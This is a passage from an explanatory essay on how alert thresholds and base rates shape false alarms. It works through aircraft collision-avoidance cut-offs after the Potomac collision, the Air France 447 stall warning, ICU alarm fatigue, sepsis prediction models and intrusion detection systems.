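MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment. For each version, it ran at least 100 simulations with different errors in the measured positions, and counted how often the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed RAs after five seconds. The NTSB reports these results:

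| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the jet, existing cut-offs | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| TCAS in the jet, RAs down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision down by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet, RAs down to 300 feet | Risk down by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr in the helicopter, TCAS in the jet unchanged | Risk down by more than 50% |

(ACAS Xr is a version for helicopters that is still in development.)

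A rough calculation shows why even a late RA could help. If it had come 15 seconds before the collision, the shortest time limit TCAS uses for RAs, and the crew had begun climbing at 1,500 feet per minute five seconds later, the jet would have been about 260 feet above the point where the aircraft collided.

ACAS Xa predicts better than TCAS but has the same altitude cut-offs, so in the simulation it made no difference to RAs until its cut-off was lowered. The draft version of ACAS Xr stops alerting below 200 feet. According to the laboratory, lowering that limit to 100 feet would make ACAS Xr much more effective in this encounter.

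These figures all describe one encounter that ended in a collision, so they are evidence about the hit rate but not about how many false alerts the same change would cause elsewhere. They also assume that pilots obey alerts promptly, which was rare among the Boston pilots. Pilots near the ground might respond faster, or they might hesitate to abandon a landing.

The NTSB also simulated a display using ADS-B In, which receives positions broadcast by other aircraft and radar positions relayed by ground stations. The display would have given the jet's crew spoken alerts with the helicopter's direction and distance, 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. Earlier, more specific alerts avoid some of the difficulty with cut-offs, because they sound while the aircraft is higher and help the crew look in the right place. But no approved ADS-B In product existed for that type of jet.

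### Recommendations and the response

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 recommendations. On the cut-offs, it asked the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could safely give traffic advisories and RAs at lower heights and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. It did not ask for lower cut-offs in TCAS itself. Other recommendations would:

- require ACAS X on new and existing airliners
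- add the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height to spoken traffic advisories
- require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions
- make the tower's conflict alert reflect how serious the conflict is

Replacing TCAS may take a long time. The NTSB wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet put ACAS Xa into operation, which contradicts Bianco's account that it had been flying on commercial aircraft for years. The NTSB seems more likely to be right, because it explains that Boeing and Airbus would not fit the system until Europe approved it in 2025.

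The FAA first responded in March 2025 by removing the stretch of the helicopter route beside the airport and banning use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. These changes lower the base rate, so they prevent collisions without any new alerts. An FAA official told the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported requiring ADS-B In, although it had declined to add any ADS-B requirements as recently as November 2024.

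In December 2025 the US Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. ALPA supports wider use of ADS-B In. A rival House bill, the ALERT Act, addressed the cut-offs more directly. As introduced, it would have required the FAA to evaluate lower cut-offs and a rulemaking committee to consider the results. The NTSB objected that this did not fully implement its recommendations. In a letter to House committee leaders on 26 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) added that the bill omitted many of its other recommendations, including the ADS-B In mandate.

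### Why not just lower the cut-off?

The main objection to lower cut-offs is that aircraft near airports often pass close to each other without danger. FAA data for January 2018 to February 2025 contain 4,067 passes within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters on two routes near Washington National, including 348 within 500 feet. Lower cut-offs could trigger RAs during some of these passes, and crews obey RAs even against a controller's instructions. Each RA could cause a crew to abandon a landing in crowded airspace.

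However, one of those passes was the collision. If every pass within 1,000 feet had triggered an RA, about 1 RA in 4,000 would have been needed to prevent a collision, which is much higher than the earlier rough estimate of 1 in 86,000 for Boston. But this comparison makes the lower cut-off look better than it is, because it uses the place where a collision happened. Most airports have had none, and the new rule would apply to all of them.

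Escape is also harder near the ground. A jet about to land is slow, with its gear and flaps extended. TCAS can't issue a descend instruction to a low aircraft, so it has no good option if the conflicting traffic is above. Over the Potomac the helicopter was below the jet, and a climb would probably have worked. But in the parallel-runway simulations, a straight climb caused a collision in 1 in 4 of the false alarms during blunders.

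Even a traffic advisory can be disruptive. NTSB investigators gave two PSA crews a traffic advisory in a simulator, at about the point where the accident crew received theirs. One captain looked for the traffic, found that their own aircraft was now too high, and abandoned the landing. Both pilots in that crew rated their workload at 7 out of 10, which is defined as intolerable on the rating scale.

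I think these objections justify testing lower cut-offs on ordinary approaches before requiring them, as the NTSB asked. But part of the original reason for the old heights is gone, so the objections aren't grounds for leaving them unchanged. We don't yet know how many extra RAs ACAS Xa would issue per 100,000 normal landings with a 300-foot cut-off.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

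A system can also inhibit an alert when its sensor readings appear unreliable. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot at the controls had raised the nose too far. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

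The warning relied on small vanes that line up with the passing air to measure the wing's angle to it. The vanes are unreliable in weak airflow, so the system rejected their readings when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which prevents false warnings. But Flight 447 was so deeply stalled, with its nose high and the air coming from below, that its measured airspeed fell below 60 knots in mid-air.

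When the pilots lowered the nose, as they needed to do to recover from the stall, the measured airspeed rose, the readings became valid again, and the warning returned. A pilot who took silence as a sign of improvement would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. This can't explain the whole accident, because the crew had not recovered during the first 54 seconds of warning either. In its 2012 report, France's air accident investigator, the BEA, recommended reviewing how stall warnings work in flight when measured speeds are very low.

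Over the Potomac, TCAS gave a traffic advisory but no RA, because designers had accepted some misses in exchange for fewer false alerts. No such trade-off justified the A330's rule in the air, where the low reading was a reason to alert the crew whether or not it was correct. An airliner that really is flying at 60 knots is in serious trouble, and if the reading is wrong, the crew needs to know that the stall warning may not work.

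## Hospital alarms: bedside monitors and sepsis scores

An intensive care monitor sounds an alarm every few minutes, whereas an airline pilot can go a whole career without a serious terrain warning. The monitor measures heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. Its alarm sounds when a reading crosses a set limit or the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm.

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients gets 187 audible alarms in a 12-hour shift. Spending one minute on each would take more than three hours.

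Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They examined seven ECG leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles, and checked them against blood pressure and oxygen readings where necessary. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false, with rates ranging from 97% for one kind of slow rhythm to 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping.

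Drew and colleagues call these percentages "false positive rates", but they are the shares of alarms that were false, so the overall PPV was about 11%. Nobody searched the recordings for abnormal rhythms that triggered no alarm, so the study gives no hit rate. One patient produced 45% of the judged alarms, so the percentages might have been quite different in a month without that patient.

Even a true alarm often required no treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. There were about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding 334 episodes in one patient that an implanted device quickly stopped. Of these alarms, 168 were true and 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, so only about 1 alarm in 300 met the guidelines for treatment.

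### Why the alarms are so often false

Hospitals set the same default alarm limits for every patient, and nurses don't always adjust them. One patient in San Francisco had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135 beats per minute, just above the default limit of 130. In six days, the monitor gave more than 15,000 alarms for the high heart rate and another 15,000 for the rhythm, which the staff already knew about. A limit of 150 would have prevented many of the heart rate alarms.

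Movement also causes false alarms. Toothbrushing can produce an ECG trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia. In one such case, six of the seven leads seemed to show a dangerous rhythm while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen displayed only two leads, so a nurse looking at it could have been misled too.

The software also failed to make full use of the leads. Drew and colleagues could see heartbeats in at least one lead during 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart and 94% of those for a pause in the heartbeat. The signal was poor in only 9% of all the false alarms, so worn or badly attached electrodes mattered less than one might expect.

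Manufacturers have little reason to reduce false alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, they deliberately choose settings with low specificity, which means a high false-alarm rate. A company may be sued if its monitor misses a cardiac arrest, while false alarms mostly burden nurses and patients. The threshold that suits the manufacturer is therefore likely to be lower than the one that suits the hospital.

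### Deaths and slow responses

In 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the hospital form of the cry-wolf effect, had contributed to the death.

National counts are harder to interpret. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) gives 80 alarm-related deaths in the database of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and more than 560 in a Food and Drug Administration database. Becker's ASC's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* dates the first figure to January 2009–June 2012 and the second to January 2005–June 2010, which works out to about 23 and 103 deaths a year. ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organization, reports that hospitals are known to underreport such events. But some "alarm-related"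 deaths may have causes other than staff being tired of alarms, such as a wrongly set limit.

Response times offer more direct evidence. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% needed no action in intensive care and 99% needed none on an ordinary ward. The researchers measured how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially serious alarm when no clinician was in the room.

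| Needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, responses were slower throughout. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest quarter became much slower. Alarm fatigue could explain both patterns, but so could workload, because a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may be busier. The study was too small to distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also classed alarms as potentially serious by type alone, and hardly any needed action, so the delays don't show that any child was harmed.

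A larger study from the same hospital is more reassuring. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and that nurses answered those in about a minute on average, while the typical response time for all alarms was more than 10 minutes. The nurses could apparently tell which alarms mattered, much as air traffic controllers can when they see the aircraft on radar.

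Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar difference in three Swedish hospitals, where staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. They estimated that an extra 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation of high-severity alarms by less than a second and low-severity ones by about 21 seconds. This is weaker evidence than the films, because staff can confirm an alarm without attending to the patient.

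Researchers still don't agree on what alarm fatigue is, according to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have measured very large numbers of needless alarms and, in some places, slower responses. It is plausible to infer from those findings and from individual cases that alarm fatigue regularly kills patients, but nobody has measured how many deaths it causes.

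### Wider limits, short delays and more signals

A hospital can reduce alarms by changing the limit or by making the monitor wait before it sounds. The delay acts as a second threshold, for how long the reading must stay beyond the limit. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* used recordings from 3,430 patients to project how many low-oxygen alarms each combination of limit and delay would produce per patient per day.

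| Delay | Oxygen limit of 81% | Limit of 85% | Limit of 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 30 s | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 s | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% removes about five-sixths of the alarms. At 85%, increasing the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of those that remain. These projections don't show how many of the removed alarms were for patients who needed help.

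The San Francisco data on ventricular tachycardia show both sides of the trade-off. Among the 168 true alarms in the table, all 12 episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds were life-threatening.

| Delay before the alarm | True alarms that still sound | Share that are life-threatening | Total delay for the 12 life-threatening episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 7% | 0 |
| 10 s | 25 | 48% | 2 minutes |
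| 30 s | 12 | 100% | 6 minutes |

Delaying the alarm by 10 seconds removes 143 needless alarms and delays the alarms for 12 emergencies by a total of 2 minutes. Waiting another 20 seconds removes only 13 more needless alarms and adds 4 minutes to that total. Per second of delay, the first 10 seconds remove about 22 times as many alarms as the next 20. Drew and colleagues consider 30 seconds too extreme, and the hospital's head of cardiac electrophysiology wanted an alarm after 10. The benefit may be larger than the table shows, because a delay would also remove some of the 3,352 false alarms for this rhythm, but Drew and colleagues don't report how long those lasted.

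The right delay depends on the condition. One cardiac unit had alarms for ECG changes that can indicate a poor blood supply to the heart. By the usual definition, the change must last at least a minute, but 91% of these alarms ended sooner. Waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have removed them without missing any case that met the definition.

Few studies have tested such changes on patients. In *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, 21 newborns spent time under both a tight and a loose oxygen alarm setting, in random order. The loose setting cut oxygen alarms by 69%, from a median of 5.2 an hour to 1.6. The babies spent similar amounts of time with dangerously low or high oxygen under both settings. However, 11 of the 14 long episodes of high oxygen happened under the loose setting. If both settings were equally safe and the episodes were independent,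 a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A machine adjusted the babies' oxygen automatically, so they depended less on a nurse's response than most patients do.

Reminders can also prompt nurses to adjust alarm limits for each patient. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) compared nurses who had a reminder tool with a control group. Those with the tool adjusted limits and canceled unnecessary measurements more often. They also had fewer repeated alarms than before they began using it, but something else may have changed at the same time.

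Combining signals addresses the cause more directly than moving a limit. If the San Francisco software had recognized every heartbeat visible in at least one lead, it could have avoided about 2,250 false alarms for stopped or paused hearts, a fifth of all false alarms judged. A rule that accepts a heartbeat in any lead could also suppress a true alarm if electrical noise in one lead resembles a heartbeat. Engineers would need to test for this before relying on the rule.

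*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found that benefits varied. The review could not establish that combining several measures worked better than using a single one, and it found little direct evidence on whether improvements lasted.

### Checking a patient is not like flying a manoeuvre

Adding ECG leads helps separate harmless events from hazardous ones, much as adding a terrain map to a ground proximity warning does. Nurses also have the same reason as pilots to doubt an alarm that is usually false. But terrain warnings are so rare that pilots get few false ones even at a PPV of 12%, while a similar PPV in intensive care means false alarms all day.

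The usual response to a bedside alarm is also much safer than the response to a cockpit warning. A crew that gets a "pull up" warning has to climb at once, while a nurse can look at the patient first. A needless check takes a minute or two and rarely hurts anyone. Hospitals can therefore tolerate a low PPV for each alarm, provided the total number of alarms leaves nurses enough time for the rest of their work.

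This is no longer true if staff treat the alarm instead of the patient. From the late 1960s, coronary care nurses had standing orders to give drugs when a monitor detected certain patterns of extra heartbeats. In 1989, a large trial found that patients given such drugs died more often than those given a placebo. The response to the alarm caused the harm, as an unneeded climb can cause a collision, but here the alarms were true. Doctors no longer treat these extra beats, but the San Francisco monitors still sent 854,901 silent messages about them in a month.

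### Patients evaluated per true case

Hospitals also use software that combines several measurements to predict which patients are about to get worse. An early warning score, for instance, turns vital signs into a single number, and staff assess the patient when the number crosses a threshold. Researchers usually judge these scores by the area under the ROC curve.

Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, argue that the C-statistic, or area under the curve, is misleading because serious deterioration is rare on ordinary wards, at about 0.02 events per patient-day. With a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the PPV is 67%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 4%, the PPV halves to 34%, but the area under the curve in the simple bell-curve model falls only from 0.9995 to 0.998.

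They recommend reporting the hit rate together with either the PPV, the number of alerts per day or the number of patients evaluated per true case. The last is 1 divided by the PPV, but it makes the workload easier to picture. At a PPV of 20%, staff evaluate five patients for each one who is really deteriorating. Their example compares two invented scores.

| | Red score | Blue score |
|---|---|---|
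| Area under the ROC curve | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Hit rate at the chosen threshold | 85% | 70% |
| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| Patients evaluated per true case | 9 | 3 |
| Alerts per 100 patients per day | 16 | 6 |

(A hit rate of 70% and a PPV of 30% would actually give the Blue score about five alerts a day.)

Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the Blue score despite its smaller area under the curve, but the choice is less clear than they suggest. Among 100 patients, about two deteriorate each day. The Red score catches 0.3 more of them per day than the Blue score and causes about 10 more alerts, which means more than 30 extra checks for each extra case. If a check takes five minutes, the hospital would spend nearly three hours to find one more patient early, which might be worthwhile if it has enough nurses.

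Too few alerts can also be a problem. In their experience, staff who rarely get one become unfamiliar with what to do next.

### The Epic sepsis model and its revision

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had properly tested it.

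*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a hit rate of 33%. The false-alarm rate was 17%, so d′ was only about 0.5. The PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

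Epic had reported a much better result. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributes the difference to how each side defined the onset of sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still had the first version.

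In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had retrained it. For comparison, they set the threshold in each system to give a 60% hit rate.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
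| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score used as the threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere. At the same hit rate, the old version's PPV was between 7% and 14%. The model separated septic patients from others best at MetroHealth, but its PPV was lower there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differ too much between hospitals for one to safely copy another's.

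The 60% hit rate leaves out some early cases. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the hit rate there from 60% to 42%.

The PPVs in the table are calculated per hospital visit, but staff get alerts from individual scores. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found 21 to 35 alerts per true case.

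In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without retraining at three Boston-area hospitals and found an even bigger difference. The area under the curve was 0.86 when counted per patient, with six false alerts for each true one, but 0.62 when counted per score, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For example, it ignores false alerts given long before a patient becomes septic. Patients without sepsis also usually go home sooner, so they have less time to trigger a false alert.

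Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden, though they warn that it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In the Boston data, silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the area to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts were silencing later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. The harm in practice would depend on what staff did after the first alert, since a silenced second alert might not matter if they were already watching the patient closely.

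Wong and colleagues write that the published results for COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System are generally better than those for Epic's new version. But *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) notes that such results depend heavily on how common sepsis is in the data and how researchers define it. A fair ranking would require testing the systems on the same patients.

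### Alerts that come too late, and alerts that change the outcome

An alert can count as a hit without helping anyone. If the score crosses the threshold after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a simple comparison with the final diagnosis can still count the alert as a hit. The first version of Epic's sepsis score made this more likely because it used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's existing suspicion of infection could raise the score.

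In the 2021 Michigan test, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate 38 patients, not eight, to find one whom the alert might have helped. For the new version, Wong and colleagues repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Alerts that came before the first sign of suspicion typically did so by 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

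Treatment can also change the outcome that researchers use to score the alert. Under the definition in Wong and colleagues' study, a patient has sepsis only if staff order a culture, give antibiotics and record signs of organ failure. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts would be true if nobody saw them. If the alerts lead doctors to test and treat five more patients whose organs are failing for reasons other than sepsis, those patients count as septic and the PPV rises to 25%. If prompt treatment instead prevents organ failure in five of the 20, those alerts count as false and the PPV falls to 15%, even though they helped prevent harm. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the alerts, just as they can't when pilots obey collision alerts.

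Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common after the new version arrived as before, which suggests that the effect was small. But the older version was already giving alerts in those hospitals, so the comparison can't detect any effect that both versions shared. The Boston hospitals avoided this problem by running the model without showing anyone the scores. The model's area under the curve there was 0.86, within the range that Wong and colleagues found, which is some further reassurance.

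A silent test shows how well a model predicts but not whether its alerts help patients. To test that, researchers can send nurses alerts for some patients and not for others. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (2025) describes such a trial on two surgical wards in London. All 200 patients will wear the same sensors, but the system will send alerts for only a randomly chosen half. If patients stay for five days on average and deteriorate at the usual rate of 0.02 events per patient-day, the trial will include about 20 deteriorations, far too few to show whether the alerts save lives.

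## Anomaly detectors in computer networks and public-health data

In the hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis model, between 2% and 6% of patients had sepsis. On a computer network, the share of recorded events that belong to an attack can be a thousand times smaller. An intrusion detection system has to find those few events. Signature detectors look for patterns listed in advance, such as the traces of a known attack. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever is unusual. They can catch new kinds of attack, but they also flag a lot of unusual activity that is harmless.

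### Twenty records in a million

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit how useful intrusion detection systems can be. The fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses the example of a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who has other duties. The computers log about a million records a day. Intruders make at most two attempts a day, and each attempt leaves traces in about 10 records. That makes 20 intrusion records in a million, a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

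If the detector flags all 20 harmful records, it can flag only 10 of the 999,980 harmless ones for two-thirds of its alerts to be true. That is a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The table applies Bayes' rule to other settings.

| False-alarm rate | PPV with a hit rate of 100% | PPV with a hit rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 67% | 58% |
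| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 93% |

Axelsson gives matching figures of 66%, 58% and about 2%. The hit rate has little effect on the PPV. Missing 30% of the intrusion records lowers the PPV from 67% to 58%, while ten times as many false alarms lower it from 67% to 17%. Catching 70% of intrusion records with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a d′ of about 4.8.

Several detectors in published tests had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times the target. The anomaly detectors generally did worst, while a few others came close to the target. But the largest of those tests used simulated traffic, and its detectors did much worse on new attacks.

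Axelsson wanted at least half the alerts to be true. He based this on research in power stations and factories because nobody had run such an experiment with network alerts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later did, with 51 participants recruited mainly through a university. Each participant decided which of 50 alerts about logins from two distant cities to pass to a senior analyst. 25 of the alerts were real for one group and 7 for the other.

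The two groups did not differ significantly in how many real attacks they caught. Participants with mostly false alerts took longer over each one, 21 seconds against 16, and on average only 42% of the alerts they passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The base rate can explain this drop without any difference in judgment. A person who matches that other group's averages, catching 78% of real attacks with a PPV of 80%, wrongly passes on about 20% of the false alerts. With 7 real alerts and 43 false ones, the same person's PPV would be about 39%.

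So a PPV of 14% did not make people give up during the roughly 20 minutes they spent judging alerts, with no other work to do. The experiment can't show what they would do after a year.

### What counts as one event?

Axelsson sometimes groups the million records into 100,000 events of 10 records each, with two intrusions among them. The base rate is still 1 in 50,000, so the PPV doesn't change. But the security officer's work may change a lot because alerts are not independent.

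Suppose the detector flags 20 records from two intrusions and 10 harmless records. If the 10 false alerts are unrelated, the officer has 12 incidents to investigate, and two of them (17%) are real. If one faulty program caused all 10, the officer has three incidents to investigate, and two of them (67%) are real.

The hit rate also depends on how records are grouped. If each intrusion produces 10 records and a detector has an independent 11% chance of flagging each one, it will flag at least one record in about 70% of intrusions. If the 10 records are so alike that the detector flags all of them or none, it needs a 70% chance of flagging each record to reach the same hit rate.

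The target of 1 in 100,000 also depends on how much the site logs. If the computers produced 10 million records a day and the number of intrusion records stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in a million. Axelsson expected this problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

### Choosing a setting by its cost

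A minimum PPV is a poor way to choose a threshold if missing an attack is very expensive. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a decision tree instead. The detector either gives an alert or doesn't, the administrator either responds or doesn't, and an intrusion is either present or not. At each decision the administrator takes the cheaper option, which may mean ignoring an alert or responding without one. Let C be the cost of a miss, in units of one false alarm. With the symbols from the first section, the expected cost per session is:

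min[Cp(1 − H), (1 − p)(1 − F)] + min[CpH, (1 − p)F]

The first bracket covers sessions without an alert, and the second covers sessions with one. Each bracket lists the cost of doing nothing, then the cost of responding.

The example uses a 1998 test by the US defense research agency DARPA, which simulated the network traffic of an air force base. The traffic included 43 intrusions among 660,000 sessions in one day. The detector has five possible settings, and a miss is treated as 500 times as bad as a false alarm. At all five settings, responding to every alert and only to alerts minimizes the loss, so the daily loss is 500 times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms.

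| Hit rate | False alarms per day | Missed intrusions per day | PPV | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 | 17.2 | 66% | 8,610 |
| 66% | 33 | 14.6 | 46% | 7,340 |
| 68% | 46 | 13.8 | 39% | 6,930 |
| 70% | 66 | 12.9 | 31% | 6,520 |
| 72% | 99 | 12.0 | 24% | 6,120 |

The loosest setting has the lowest expected loss, as Ulvila and Gaffney also found, although three-quarters of its alerts are false. An administrator who insisted that half the alerts be true would have to choose the strictest setting, which would miss five more intrusions a day but avoid 86 false alarms. That trade is worthwhile only if one miss is less bad than about 17 false alarms.

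The best setting depends on how often attacks occur. At the same cost ratio, the strictest setting is best if fewer than one session in a million is an intrusion. But below 1 in 15 million, the administrator should ignore the detector, and above about 1 in 140, it is better to treat every session as an intrusion.

A second detector of the same quality would cut the daily cost to about 1,900 if the administrator responded to an alert from either one, even though the PPV would fall to 17%. These figures assume that the detectors err independently. If they miss the same well-hidden attacks, the second one adds only false alarms.

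### Attackers who respond to the threshold

Attackers, unlike the mountains in a terrain warning system, can react to a new threshold. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) compares the cost-based method, which takes the attack frequency as given, with game theory, which treats it as the attackers' choice.

Suppose an attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 if caught. The attacker can expect to gain from attacking only if the chance of detection is below 75%, so lowering the threshold enough to raise the hit rate from 70% to 80% would deter attacks. Once the attackers leave, nearly every alert is false. An administrator who then recalculated the threshold from the new, very low base rate would raise it, which would lower the hit rate, and the attackers would come back.

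Cavusoglu and Raghunathan found that firms usually have lower costs when they set a detector's sensitivity using game theory rather than decision theory, because decision theory often makes the detector too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But game theory requires an estimate of what attackers stand to gain and lose, which is harder to obtain than an estimate of how often they attack.

Attackers can also make detection harder by varying a known attack until it no longer matches the signature, or by gradually training an anomaly detector to treat their activity as normal. Axelsson repeats advice from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

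### Waiting for another signal

An administrator can wait before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long, using the kind of dynamic programming that produced the ACAS X tables. The best policy is hard to apply in practice, so the paper also tests a simpler one that doesn't look as far ahead. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of alerts.

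For example, suppose 1 user account in 1,000 belongs to an intruder. In any hour, an intruder has a 50% chance of triggering an alert and an ordinary user has a 2% chance. After one alert, the probability that the account belongs to an intruder is 2.4%. If there is no alert in the next hour, the probability falls to 1.3%. If there is a second alert, it rises to 38%, and a third alert in the hour after that raises it to 94%.

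If an hour of intrusion does as much harm as 10 wrongful lockouts, waiting an hour after the first alert causes average harm equal to 0.24 wrongful lockouts. Locking the account at once causes average harm of 0.98, because the user is almost certainly innocent. If an hour of intrusion were as harmful as 50 wrongful lockouts, the average harm from waiting would be 1.2, and the administrator should lock the account immediately.

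*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in its model, a best policy is to respond once the probability of an intrusion, given all the alerts so far, passes a threshold. That probability is hard to calculate. A user who triggers an alert by working through a foreign server will probably trigger another an hour later, so the second alert may add very little evidence of an intrusion.

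### The site where 0.01% of alerts were true

Only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one site were linked to true attacks, according to a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. (A security operations center is the team that monitors an organization's computers.) The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 578 days between December 2020 and July 2022.

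| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

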